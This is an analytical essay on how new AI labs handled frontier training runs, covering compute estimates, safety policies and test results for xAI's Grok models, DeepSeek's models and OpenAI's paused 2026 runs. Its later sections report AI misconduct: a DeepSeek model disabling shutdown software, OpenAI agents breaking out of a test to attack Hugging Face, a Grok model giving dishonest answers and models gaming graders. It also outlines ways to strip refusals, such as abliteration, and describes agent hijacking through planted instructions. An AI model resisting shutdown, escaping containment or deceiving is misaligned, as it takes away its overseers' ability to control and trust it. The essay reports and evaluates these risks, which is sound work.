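Once the threshold is met, the policy calls for Anthropic to monitor its own AI development more tightly, do ambitious security research and study more closely how its models behave. It doesn't require Anthropic to stop training. Under the 2023 rules, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

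### What a new lab could copy

A new lab could write a policy in a few weeks by copying from the dozen that exist, but building tests that show when a model has reached the policy's thresholds is much harder. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has a policy that includes conditions for halting development. But when METR compared the policies, Magic had only promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities before it deployed frontier coding models.

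Forecasting a model's average error is also cheap. A run with a thousandth of the compute would cost the example lab about $280,000, and a dozen such runs would cost a little over 1% as much as the main run. Getting partly trained models to test would cost almost nothing extra, because developers already save copies, called checkpoints, during a run in case a machine fails. Spending 1% of the run's cost on bringing out dangerous abilities at each of three checkpoints would come to $8.4 million.

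The skills are harder for a new lab to get. In 2023 Anthropic expected that testing ASL-3 safeguards properly would take world-class experts at least many dozens of hours per subject. Few people know both how to make a biological weapon and how to get information about one out of a language model, and the established labs already employ or consult many of them. A new lab would also need years to build security against professional thieves.

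A new lab would also struggle to afford a pause. At $2 per chip-hour, Inflection's 22,000 chips would have cost about $1 million a day while idle. A training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have needed about 600,000 chips, which would have cost about $29 million a day while idle. A month's pause would have used up more than half the money the company had raised. An established lab can use its chips to answer customers' questions during a pause.

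The most important thing a new lab lacks is a previous model. It can read what other companies found at a similar scale, but their models had different data and training, and the most important details are often redacted. The lab could instead train three smaller models, with 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 of the planned compute, and test each one with all its fine-tuning and tools before it starts the large one. The last of the three would be only one fourfold step in compute below the planned model. Together they would add about a third to the cost, or about $92 million for the example lab.

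## xAI: a new lab whose models used over 20 times GPT-4's compute

Elon Musk and the other signers of a March 2023 letter asked labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. In July of that year he founded xAI, which went on to train such models. The lab started with no earlier models and no safety record. One of its training runs was roughly the size that Suleyman had planned but never carried out, so xAI's history is some evidence about what happens when a new lab trains a model that large.

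### Colossus

xAI trains its Grok models in Memphis, Tennessee, on a cluster called Colossus. It came online over the Labor Day weekend of 2024 with 100,000 H100s, more than any other single AI cluster had, according to Fortune (2024), and Musk said the whole job had taken 122 days. Inflection had planned for 22,000 of the same chips. At 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s can match GPT-4's training compute in about six days and do ten times as much in two months.

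By May 2025 the cluster had more than 200,000 chips, and xAI intended to reach a million (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The research firm SemiAnalysis put the cluster's power supply at roughly 300 megawatts. In about ten months, 200,000 H100s could do a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's, the larger of the two runs in the listeners' question to Suleyman. So by mid-2025 a new lab had enough chips for such a run, although xAI isn't known to have tried one.

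### How large Grok 3 and Grok 4 were

xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025. Working from the chips, the training time and public statements by xAI and Musk, Epoch AI put its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 22 times GPT-4. That made Grok 3 the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that three US states have since adopted.

Public statements about Grok 3's training don't agree very well. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025) gives 100,000 H100s and ten times the compute of Grok 2, while Social Media Today gives 200,000 chips. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP would take 135 days on 100,000 chips and 67 days on 200,000. Colossus had been running for about 24 weeks (168 days) when Grok 3 came out, so either chip count is possible. But ten times Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 2 is only 3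 × 10^26 FLOP, or 14 times GPT-4's compute.

Epoch AI labels its Grok 3 estimate "high-precision", but according to its notes on method, even its most confident class of estimates has a 90% range of a factor of three in either direction. For Grok 3, that would mean between 7 and 66 times GPT-4's compute. The low end would still be above 10^26 FLOP.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Its training compute is harder to estimate because so much of the training was RL. xAI said in its release post, *Grok 4* (2025), that it had used its 200,000-chip cluster to run RL "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that this was ten times the RL compute of Grok 3.

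"Pretraining scale" could refer to chip time or to the number of operations. In RL, the model spends much of its time writing long answers one token at a time, which leaves most of each chip's arithmetic capacity idle. In a study of AI companies' computing costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, a chip performs half as many operations in an hour of RL as in an hour of pre-training.

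The table assumes that Grok 4 had as much pre-training as Epoch estimates for Grok 3.

| Meaning of "pretraining scale" | RL compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Times GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever fits Epoch AI's total for Grok 4 | 0.4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 24 |
| As much chip time as pre-training | 2.3 × 10^26 | 6.9 × 10^26 | 33 |
| As many operations as pre-training | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.2 × 10^26 | 44 |

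These totals can be checked against Epoch AI's separate estimate that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that many hours would yield 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the total in the last row is impossible unless xAI did part of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. Even Epoch's own total would require 57% of peak speed. At the usual 30 to 50%, the same chip-hours would yield 13 to 21 times GPT-4's compute.

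"Over 20 times GPT-4" is therefore the best published estimate for both models, but 13 times would not be very surprising. Epoch warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant. It estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, about a third of the total Inflection had raised. Epoch got the same figure using rental prices as it did using the purchase price of the hardware plus electricity, but both calculations rely on the same guess about chip-hours.

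### What xAI published when it released them

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt "red line" policies for evaluating the risks of frontier models. According to Fortune (2025), they also committed to disclosing what their models could do. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the companies, including xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

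xAI had published a draft of its policy that month, eight pages long, and released Grok 3 a few days later. It gave itself until 10 May to finish the policy and missed the deadline, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) included some advice for the company: assess risks more seriously, publish the evaluations in future model cards, and bring the draft up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies.

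xAI released Grok 4 that same month without a model card (also called a system card), the developer's report on a model's abilities, dangers and safety tests. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI said it had tested the model internally, but that it didn't publish the results.

Unusually, researchers at rival labs objected in public. Futurism quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the launch "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who pointed out that Google DeepMind, Meta and even China's DeepSeek normally published such reports. Barak also criticised a "companion mode", which he thought would worsen users' emotional dependence on chatbots. Working for competitors may have made both men readier to complain, but anyone could check that the report was missing.

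On 20 August, six weeks after the release, xAI published a model card and a finished policy. Under the policy (xAI, 2025), the company could release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

The MASK test compares what a model says when lying would be useful with what it says it believes when asked separately. Grok 4 contradicted its stated beliefs in 43% of cases, even when instructed to be honest, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). That is under xAI's limit, but xAI published the limit and the score on the same day, so outsiders can't tell whether it set the limit before it knew the score.

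The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls both thresholds nearly meaningless and points out that xAI never said whether Grok 4 had met the threshold for restricted questions. The model card shows that Grok 4 did well on a different test, answering at most 1% of a broad set of harmful requests even when testers tried to trick it.

The other problem is that the good results relied heavily on the system prompt, a block of instructions that xAI puts in front of every conversation. It was the company's main protection against dishonesty and a large part of its protection against misuse. Such instructions are easy to add and can work well, but anyone who steals the parameters can leave them out. According to the LessWrong post, xAI apparently added the instructions against misuse only in late August. If so, Grok 4 was on sale for about six weeks without the safeguard that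 helped produce those refusal rates.

### The antisemitic replies and the sexualised images

The system prompt had already caused trouble in July, when the version of Grok built into Musk's social network X posted a series of antisemitic replies to users in the days before Grok 4's launch. People first suspected a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, but on 12 July xAI blamed other lines, including one that told the model it was not afraid to offend people (Willison, 2025).

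Willison also passed on an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the prompt at all. Bicking argued that a small change to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI's training must have been much laxer. He may have overstated this, since people do find jailbreaks for other models. But a jailbreak usually takes some effort by someone who wants the bad output, whereas xAI triggered it by accident.

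The problem behind the second scandal had been reported months earlier. In May 2025, 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quoted a TechCrunch report that Grok would undress women in photos when asked. Around the turn of 2026, X users began asking it to do this on a large scale, often in public replies to a woman's own post, and some of the pictures were of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a formal investigation of X, and California's attorney general and the European Commission started their own. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes.

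xAI had had more than seven months to fix this. It had also written a new policy in the meantime. xAI (2025) dated it 30 December, about when the wave of images began, and wrote it to comply with California's SB 53. That law is about catastrophic risks, so a company could follow it perfectly and still release a tool that undresses people.

### xAI's models and safety practice in 2026

xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and trades as SpaceXAI. In April 2026 it published results for Grok 4.20 that were worse than Grok 4's in two respects. On AgentHarm, which measures whether a model will carry out malicious tasks with tools, Grok 4.20 failed 30% of the time, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), against 14% for Grok 4. On AgentDojo, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, the attacks succeeded 33% of the time instead of 2%. The company may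 have changed how it ran the tests, but a sixteenfold rise is hard to explain that way.

The policy improved on paper in June. xAI (2026) now requires safety evaluations before any public release and promises to continue developing a model only if the risks are acceptable. Six months earlier, METR had found no condition for halting development in xAI's policy. The new version covers four kinds of risk, taken from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and requires a full assessment at least once a year. But xAI removed the two numerical limits without setting new ones, so readers can no longer check a result against a limit, as they could compare 43% with the 50% in the 2025 policy.

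xAI published the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on 12 August, the day it released the model. The card covers cyberattacks, biology, jailbreaks and mental health, though xAI says the card's main purpose is to show what the model is good at. Five days later, xAI corrected several results, including those for self-harm and MASK.

xAI gives no training compute for Grok 4.6, only that the model belongs to a "1.5T-scale" family, which presumably means 1.5 trillion parameters. If we guess that xAI trained it on 30 trillion tokens and every parameter is active, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training, 13 times GPT-4's compute. If only a tenth of the parameters are active, the result is barely more than GPT-4's. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI's best model took more compute than Grok 3 or far less. The company could certainly do a larger run, since Epoch AI ranked its second site,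 Colossus 2, as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts.

### How outsiders grade xAI

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter that Musk signed. A panel of researchers and governance specialists marks each company on its efforts to manage immediate harms and catastrophic risks, in domains including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute then converts the marks into American school grades, from 4.3 points for an A+ to 0 for an F (Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025)).

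In the July 2026 edition, xAI got a failing grade and fell from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The scandal over the images came between the two editions and may have contributed. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral also failed, and Anthropic came first with only a C+.

Researchers at Stanford look only at transparency, checking whether a developer has disclosed each fact on a list. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, for example, concludes that xAI's privacy policy contains some information about training on users' conversations but doesn't directly answer the researchers' question.

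WIRED reported that several AI safety nonprofits had signed a letter to investors arguing that xAI's poor record could complicate SpaceX's plan to sell shares to the public. Guidelight AI Standards, a group co-founded by two former OpenAI employees, co-wrote the letter.

These assessments mostly measure a company's conduct and what it discloses, so a careful lab with a very dangerous model might get a higher grade than a careless lab whose model is too weak to do much damage. Still, if a lab doesn't publish its tests, outsiders can't tell whether its next model is dangerous.

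### Which harms came from the size of the models

The sexualised images had almost nothing to do with model size. In mid-2025, Epoch AI searched for large models and found no image generator trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which is less than half of GPT-4's compute. Stable Diffusion 3, a well-known generator, used less than a hundredth of that. xAI caused the harm by releasing an image generator with too few restrictions on a social network with hundreds of millions of users, and a lab that had never trained a large language model could have done the same.

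Suleyman's remarks about GPT-3's toxic output suggest that a smaller model could also have written the antisemitic replies. Size may have played a minor part, because larger models are generally better at following instructions. xAI relied on this ability when it told Grok 4 in the system prompt to refuse dangerous requests, but the same ability makes a model follow a badly written prompt more closely.

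In biology, however, Grok 4 beat human experts on two tests. On practical virology, it scored 60% through xAI's developer interface and 71% on the web, while experts averaged 22%. On finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, it scored 47% to the experts' 38%. xAI removed the safeguards for these tests, and it rightly notes that a high score shows what a model could help with, not how likely anyone is to misuse it. Nobody is known to have made a weapon with Grok's help, but this ability is dangerous, and a much smaller model from 2023 would probably have lacked it. More compute must be part of the reason, along with better algorithms and data.

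Larger training runs also burn more fuel. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, apparently mostly from mobile gas turbines, and emitted about 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly what 11,000 Americans emit in a year. People who worry about large training runs seldom have emissions in mind, but emissions are the only harm that certainly grew with the compute.

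The training itself could also have gone wrong. xAI used reinforcement learning, at a scale it called unprecedented, to teach Grok 4 to use a code interpreter and a web browser. It did not explain in its release post or model card how it had kept the model contained. No escape or break-in during that training is known, but if the model had tried something smaller, probably only xAI would have seen it.

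xAI also uses its models to build new ones. It had Grok 4.5 models write worked examples for training Grok 4.6, whose model card has a chapter on how well it does AI research. A hidden flaw in one model could pass to the next in this way, although xAI says it screened the examples with automatic checks.

Epoch estimates that training Grok 3 took about seven times as much compute as training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month, and about three times as much as training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were building gigawatt-scale clusters by the time SemiAnalysis wrote about Colossus, though they may well have done so even without xAI.

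Grok 4 is also a counterexample to one of Suleyman's premises, that larger models are easier to align. It used perhaps 24 times GPT-4's compute, yet it lies in 43% of test cases. That result fits better with what xAI wrote in its 2025 policy, that greater scale may make a model more accurate without making it more honest. However, the test puts the model under pressure to lie, and other developers' models of a similar size might do better.

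### xAI's defence

In its policies, xAI describes scenarios in which people lose control of an AI as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It prefers to measure things it can observe, such as dishonesty and hacking ability. In August 2025 it judged the risks of misuse and loss of control to be low for Grok 4, partly because outside testers had found the model worse than a human professional at carrying out complete cyberattacks. The company also argues that having Grok on X makes it safer, because millions of people see what it does and xAI can respond quickly.

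This argument has some merit. The antisemitic replies were public, and xAI had to explain them within days. A rival's chatbot might have said similar things in private for months. But public scrutiny works only after the harm has begun, and with the images it began long after the first warning. It also can't reveal what someone privately asks Grok about viruses. xAI admits in the same policy that private use makes outside reports less helpful for chatbots than for social networks.

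xAI again used the word "speculative" in the June 2026 policy, but that description has become harder to defend. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and in September Musk himself endorsed a slower pace of development.

A broader defence is that the fears of 2023 were overdone. A new lab with a weak safety policy trained a model with more than 20 times GPT-4's compute, and then another, and no catastrophe followed. Anyone who had predicted that such a model would be disastrous whoever built it was wrong, and should now trust their forecasts less. But few people had predicted that, and even the letter's signatories had only asked for a pause.

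Two runs without a catastrophe, Grok 3's and Grok 4's, are also weak evidence that runs of this size are safe. If 30 labs each did one such run, and every run had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 30 without one would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. Thirty runs without a catastrophe would therefore be fairly good evidence that the risk per run is below 10%, but they couldn't distinguish a 1% risk from zero, and even 1% would be far too high for a disaster that kills thousands.

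This calculation also assumes that all the runs are alike, but a run ten times larger differs from the earlier ones. When xAI tested Grok 4, it relied on the basic refusal policy against cyberattacks because the model was still weaker than a professional hacker. That argument was reasonable for Grok 4, but it won't apply to the first model that hacks better than a professional, and the lack of incidents with earlier models doesn't help predict when that model will arrive.

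## DeepSeek: a new lab that matched GPT-4 with less compute

In December 2024, two months before Grok 3 came out, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a model that rivals GPT-4 but took far less compute to train. Liang Wenfeng, who had made his money with a hedge fund, founded DeepSeek in 2023, the same year xAI was founded. People who judge a model by the size of its training run should consider V3 safer than GPT-4. But DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so anyone can download V3 and change it, and people who worry about models spreading should therefore consider it more dangerous.

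### The size of the V3 run

DeepSeek discloses far more about its training than xAI does. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its pre-training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6ND then gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a third of what Inflection-2 used, and well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Inflection could have done the run in under five days on the 22,000 H100s it planned to buy.

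The company also says that pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. Dividing the compute by the hours gives 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, or 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak, which is normal. Both figures come from DeepSeek, but they are consistent with each other.

It is harder to say how good V3 was, but it very likely matched GPT-4, which was 21 months old by then. V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, on which OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4. DeepSeek also claimed that V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were both stronger than GPT-4. That claim may be overstated, because labs tend to choose tests on which their models do well.

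### Where the savings came from

DeepSeek saved most of this compute by using only part of the network for each token. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that processes every token. Each of these layers scores how well the 256 experts suit the token and uses only the best eight. Meta's Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Its training used only slightly more text than V3's but almost 12 times as much compute.

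The difficulty is spreading tokens evenly across the experts. If a few experts get most of the tokens, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead relies mainly on adjusting each expert's score slightly after every training step, lowering it if the expert got too many tokens and raising it if the expert got too few.

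DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, as Inflection had. This made the run cheaper but didn't reduce its FLOP count, because an 8-bit multiplication still counts as one operation.

The contribution of the data is less clear. DeepSeek says it used high-quality text with a lot of mathematics and code. It published controlled comparisons for several of its other methods, including 8-bit training, but not for its choice of data.

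V3 also learned from other models. DeepSeek openly used one of its own reasoning models to write examples for the last stage of V3's training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some web pages in V3's pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. The paper says the data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately add OpenAI's answers in the final phase of pre-training.

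OpenAI alleged in January 2025 that DeepSeek had gone further and distilled OpenAI's models, but did not publish its evidence. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has since accused another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, of training its Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If such allegations are true, the compute used in the smaller training run understates the compute needed to create the model's abilities.

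Epoch AI estimated the compute used to train V2, V3's predecessor, from its test scores and got 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure was 1.0 × 10^24, so V2 performed like a typical model with over four times its compute. This suggests that DeepSeek's methods are efficient, though some of the gap may be noise, since such estimates are often off by a factor of two.

V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and needed 6.4 times less compute, so the compute needed for that level of performance fell about 2.9-fold a year. If that rate has held since, a lab could now train a model as good as V3 with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost well under $1 million in chip time.

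### What the $5.6 million leaves out

Newspapers widely repeated that V3 cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours used in all training stages by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It said plainly that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips, and presumably the cost of training the reasoning model that wrote some of V3's training examples.

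So $5.6 million is a better guide to what a competent team would pay to repeat the run using DeepSeek's published method than to what it costs to build a lab like DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates the comparable figure for Grok 4 at $490 million, or 88 times as much. But anyone who wants V3 can download its parameters for free instead of repeating the run.

### Reasoning for another $300,000

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it made by applying RL to the pre-trained V3. It first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, without showing the model any human examples of reasoning.

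For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked whether each one was right. The training software then compared every answer's reward with those of the other 15:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and A sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer, or away from it if A is negative. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A is then about +1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. The model learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong.

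During training, R1-Zero wrote increasingly long answers and began to check and revise its own steps. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added several rounds of training to produce R1.

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips. The rest of R1's training took about 80 more hours on the same number of chips, and preparing examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to about $294,000, or 5% of the figure for V3.

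R1 shows how much a test at release can miss when the developer publishes the parameters. A test of the pre-trained V3 in December 2024 would have found that it solved about one in six of these problems. A month later, the same model with some extra training solved more than three in four. Any group with the method and about $200,000 for chips could have done the training that produced R1-Zero. Even the 1% allowance in Anthropic's 2023 policy would have been only $56,000 for V3, less than a third of the cost of R1-Zero's training.

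The RL training itself was probably not dangerous. The model worked on questions with checkable answers, and it couldn't use a search engine or even a calculator. DeepSeek also avoided using a second model to grade the reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders.

### How DeepSeek's safeguards did in tests

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people can jailbreak R1 and get it to explain, for example, how to make explosives, and that its better reasoning makes such instructions more workable. They rate its built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. They rate it as safer with the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own service, but people who download R1 don't get those filters.

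In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. In a simulated office, agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware.

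The US Secretary of Commerce presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates", so the government had an interest in the outcome. The comparison also makes DeepSeek's service look less safe than it is, because CAISI ran the model on its own machines, without DeepSeek's filters (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). But a criminal would also run it that way, so this is the right test for an open-weight model. The choice of questions is also unlikely to explain a difference as large as 94% against 8%.

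CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's next-generation model, V4 Pro, and published results on ability and cost but none on safeguards. British testers found that V4 Pro occasionally refused cyberattack tasks, but that asking again a few times was enough to overcome the refusals.

CAISI did test the safeguards of another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when the testers gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a web browser's code, without saying that they meant harm. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

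Better refusal training would help only against casual misuse. CAISI points out that someone who runs a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. One method, abliteration, finds and removes the pattern in the model's internal calculations that is associated with refusing. Fine-tuning the model on harmful answers can have the same effect, and the developer can't monitor for either method.

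DeepSeek's models can also misbehave without a malicious user. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 tests on V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026 and found it safer than earlier V4 models, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. But in 39% of the tests in which the model learned it was about to be shut down, it disabled the software responsible. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. The group warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests. V4.1 Flash is a cheap model, well behind the frontier, so this kind of behaviour can emerge without the world's largest training run.

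### How far open-weight models trail

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, but on CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that are not public, so no developer could have trained on them. V4 did nearly as well as the best American models in mathematics, but it solved only 32% of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 has about 13 times V4's odds of solving a given task, so if V4 has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

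In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models since 2023, published its own estimate for cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, from beginner to expert level. It also had each model attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for an older closed model with similar results.

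| Open-weight model | Tester | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Separate cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Separate cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |

AISI concludes that the best open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open models were also far cheaper. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, although V4 Pro didn't get as far.

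AISI warns against applying its result beyond cyber ability. A lag of 4 months in hacking doesn't mean that open models are 4 months behind in biology, which requires different data and skills. AISI also says its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Kimi K3 was an early test of that. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it the strongest open-weight model so far, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. But it never gained full control of the target using any of the 41 flaws in the browser code, while the best American models did so with 20 on average.

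The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so a lab that trained its model on Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain the weaknesses of Chinese models in general, because V4 also did much worse than the leading American models on abstract puzzles and on translating programs between programming languages, which no safety filter blocks.

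### Why a lagging lab might add little risk, or a great deal

A lab in DeepSeek's position can argue that it adds little risk because stronger models already exist. For example, anyone who wanted help with a cyberattack in April 2026 could use a better model than V4. This argument works well for V3. In December 2024, the public could already use GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no one had shown that models of that level made a catastrophe much more likely, with or without safeguards.

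The argument is weaker for the models of 2026. CAISI and AISI test the best American models with the developers' external safeguards switched off. Attackers can't normally switch these off, so they have to choose between an open model that will help them and a stronger one that may refuse, and whose developer may report them or close their account.

On the simulated network, for example, the best closed model completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts with those safeguards off, and Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10. If the public version's safeguards stopped more than about 86% of such attempts, the closed model would succeed less than 10% of the time, making Kimi K3 the better tool for an attacker. An attacker could also run Kimi K3 on a private machine, where nobody else could see the failed attempts, although on a real network they might alert the victim.

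This supports the view that open weights without lasting safeguards add a risk that a larger, guarded model doesn't. AISI calls it "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a similar conclusion from AISI's results. He writes in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and the "lawless openly diffused frontier" is shrinking. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if governments restrict open ones. AISI doesn't sell models or gain from such restrictions, and its safety research relies partly on open weights.

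Open models also help defenders, who can run them privately and cheaply. Hugging Face used open models in July 2026 to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents. A new open model also adds less risk if an equally strong one is already available, as GLM-5.2 was when other labs later published theirs.

DeepSeek has now built this last comparison into its own rules. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) summarises the risk policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with other labs' models. If the new model is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek may publish its parameters after the usual safety tests. If it is at least as strong as that model but weaker than the best closed models, DeepSeek must do more analysis and an internal committee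 must approve the release. If it is at least as strong as the best closed models, DeepSeek may publish its parameters only if tests show that the risk is far enough below the limits DeepSeek considers acceptable.

DeepSeek will run these tests without the filters used in its service, which is an improvement. But the lowest tier is based on how much risk a model adds beyond that of models already available, so whenever Z.ai or Moonshot publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek can publish a stronger one too without the extra analysis.

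### Evidence that would decide between them

Most of the published tests measure either how capable a model is without its safeguards or how often it refuses. A better experiment would give the same tasks to three groups of people with similar skills. One group would have only a search engine, another the public version of the best closed model, and the third an open-weight model with its refusals removed. If the people with the open model did no better than those with the closed one, a lab behind the frontier would have good grounds for saying that its model adds little danger. If they did much better, the open model's lack of lasting safeguards would matter more than its weaker capabilities. The results may differ between hacking and biology, so researchers would have to run the experiment for both, with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps in biology.

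It would also help if investigators published how often real attackers used open models, how often they tricked closed ones, and whether those who lost access to a closed model switched to an open one. If attackers often succeeded in misusing closed models, that would suggest that the safeguards on those models give less protection than people assume, and would make open models look less exceptional.

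For cyberattacks, the 4 to 7 months that defenders get will achieve little unless software companies use the best closed models to find and fix most of the serious flaws before an open model with the same ability arrives. Researchers could measure this by testing each new open model on the flaws that closed models had found half a year earlier and counting how many can still be exploited on machines in ordinary use.

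## OpenAI's paused training runs in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test of their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which used open models to respond. In September, another OpenAI model reached the internet while it was still in training. OpenAI paused training after both incidents. No other case bears so directly on Suleyman's claim that a very large training run isn't dangerous in itself.

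### From the July break-in to the November rules

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models hacked Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI did not name. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

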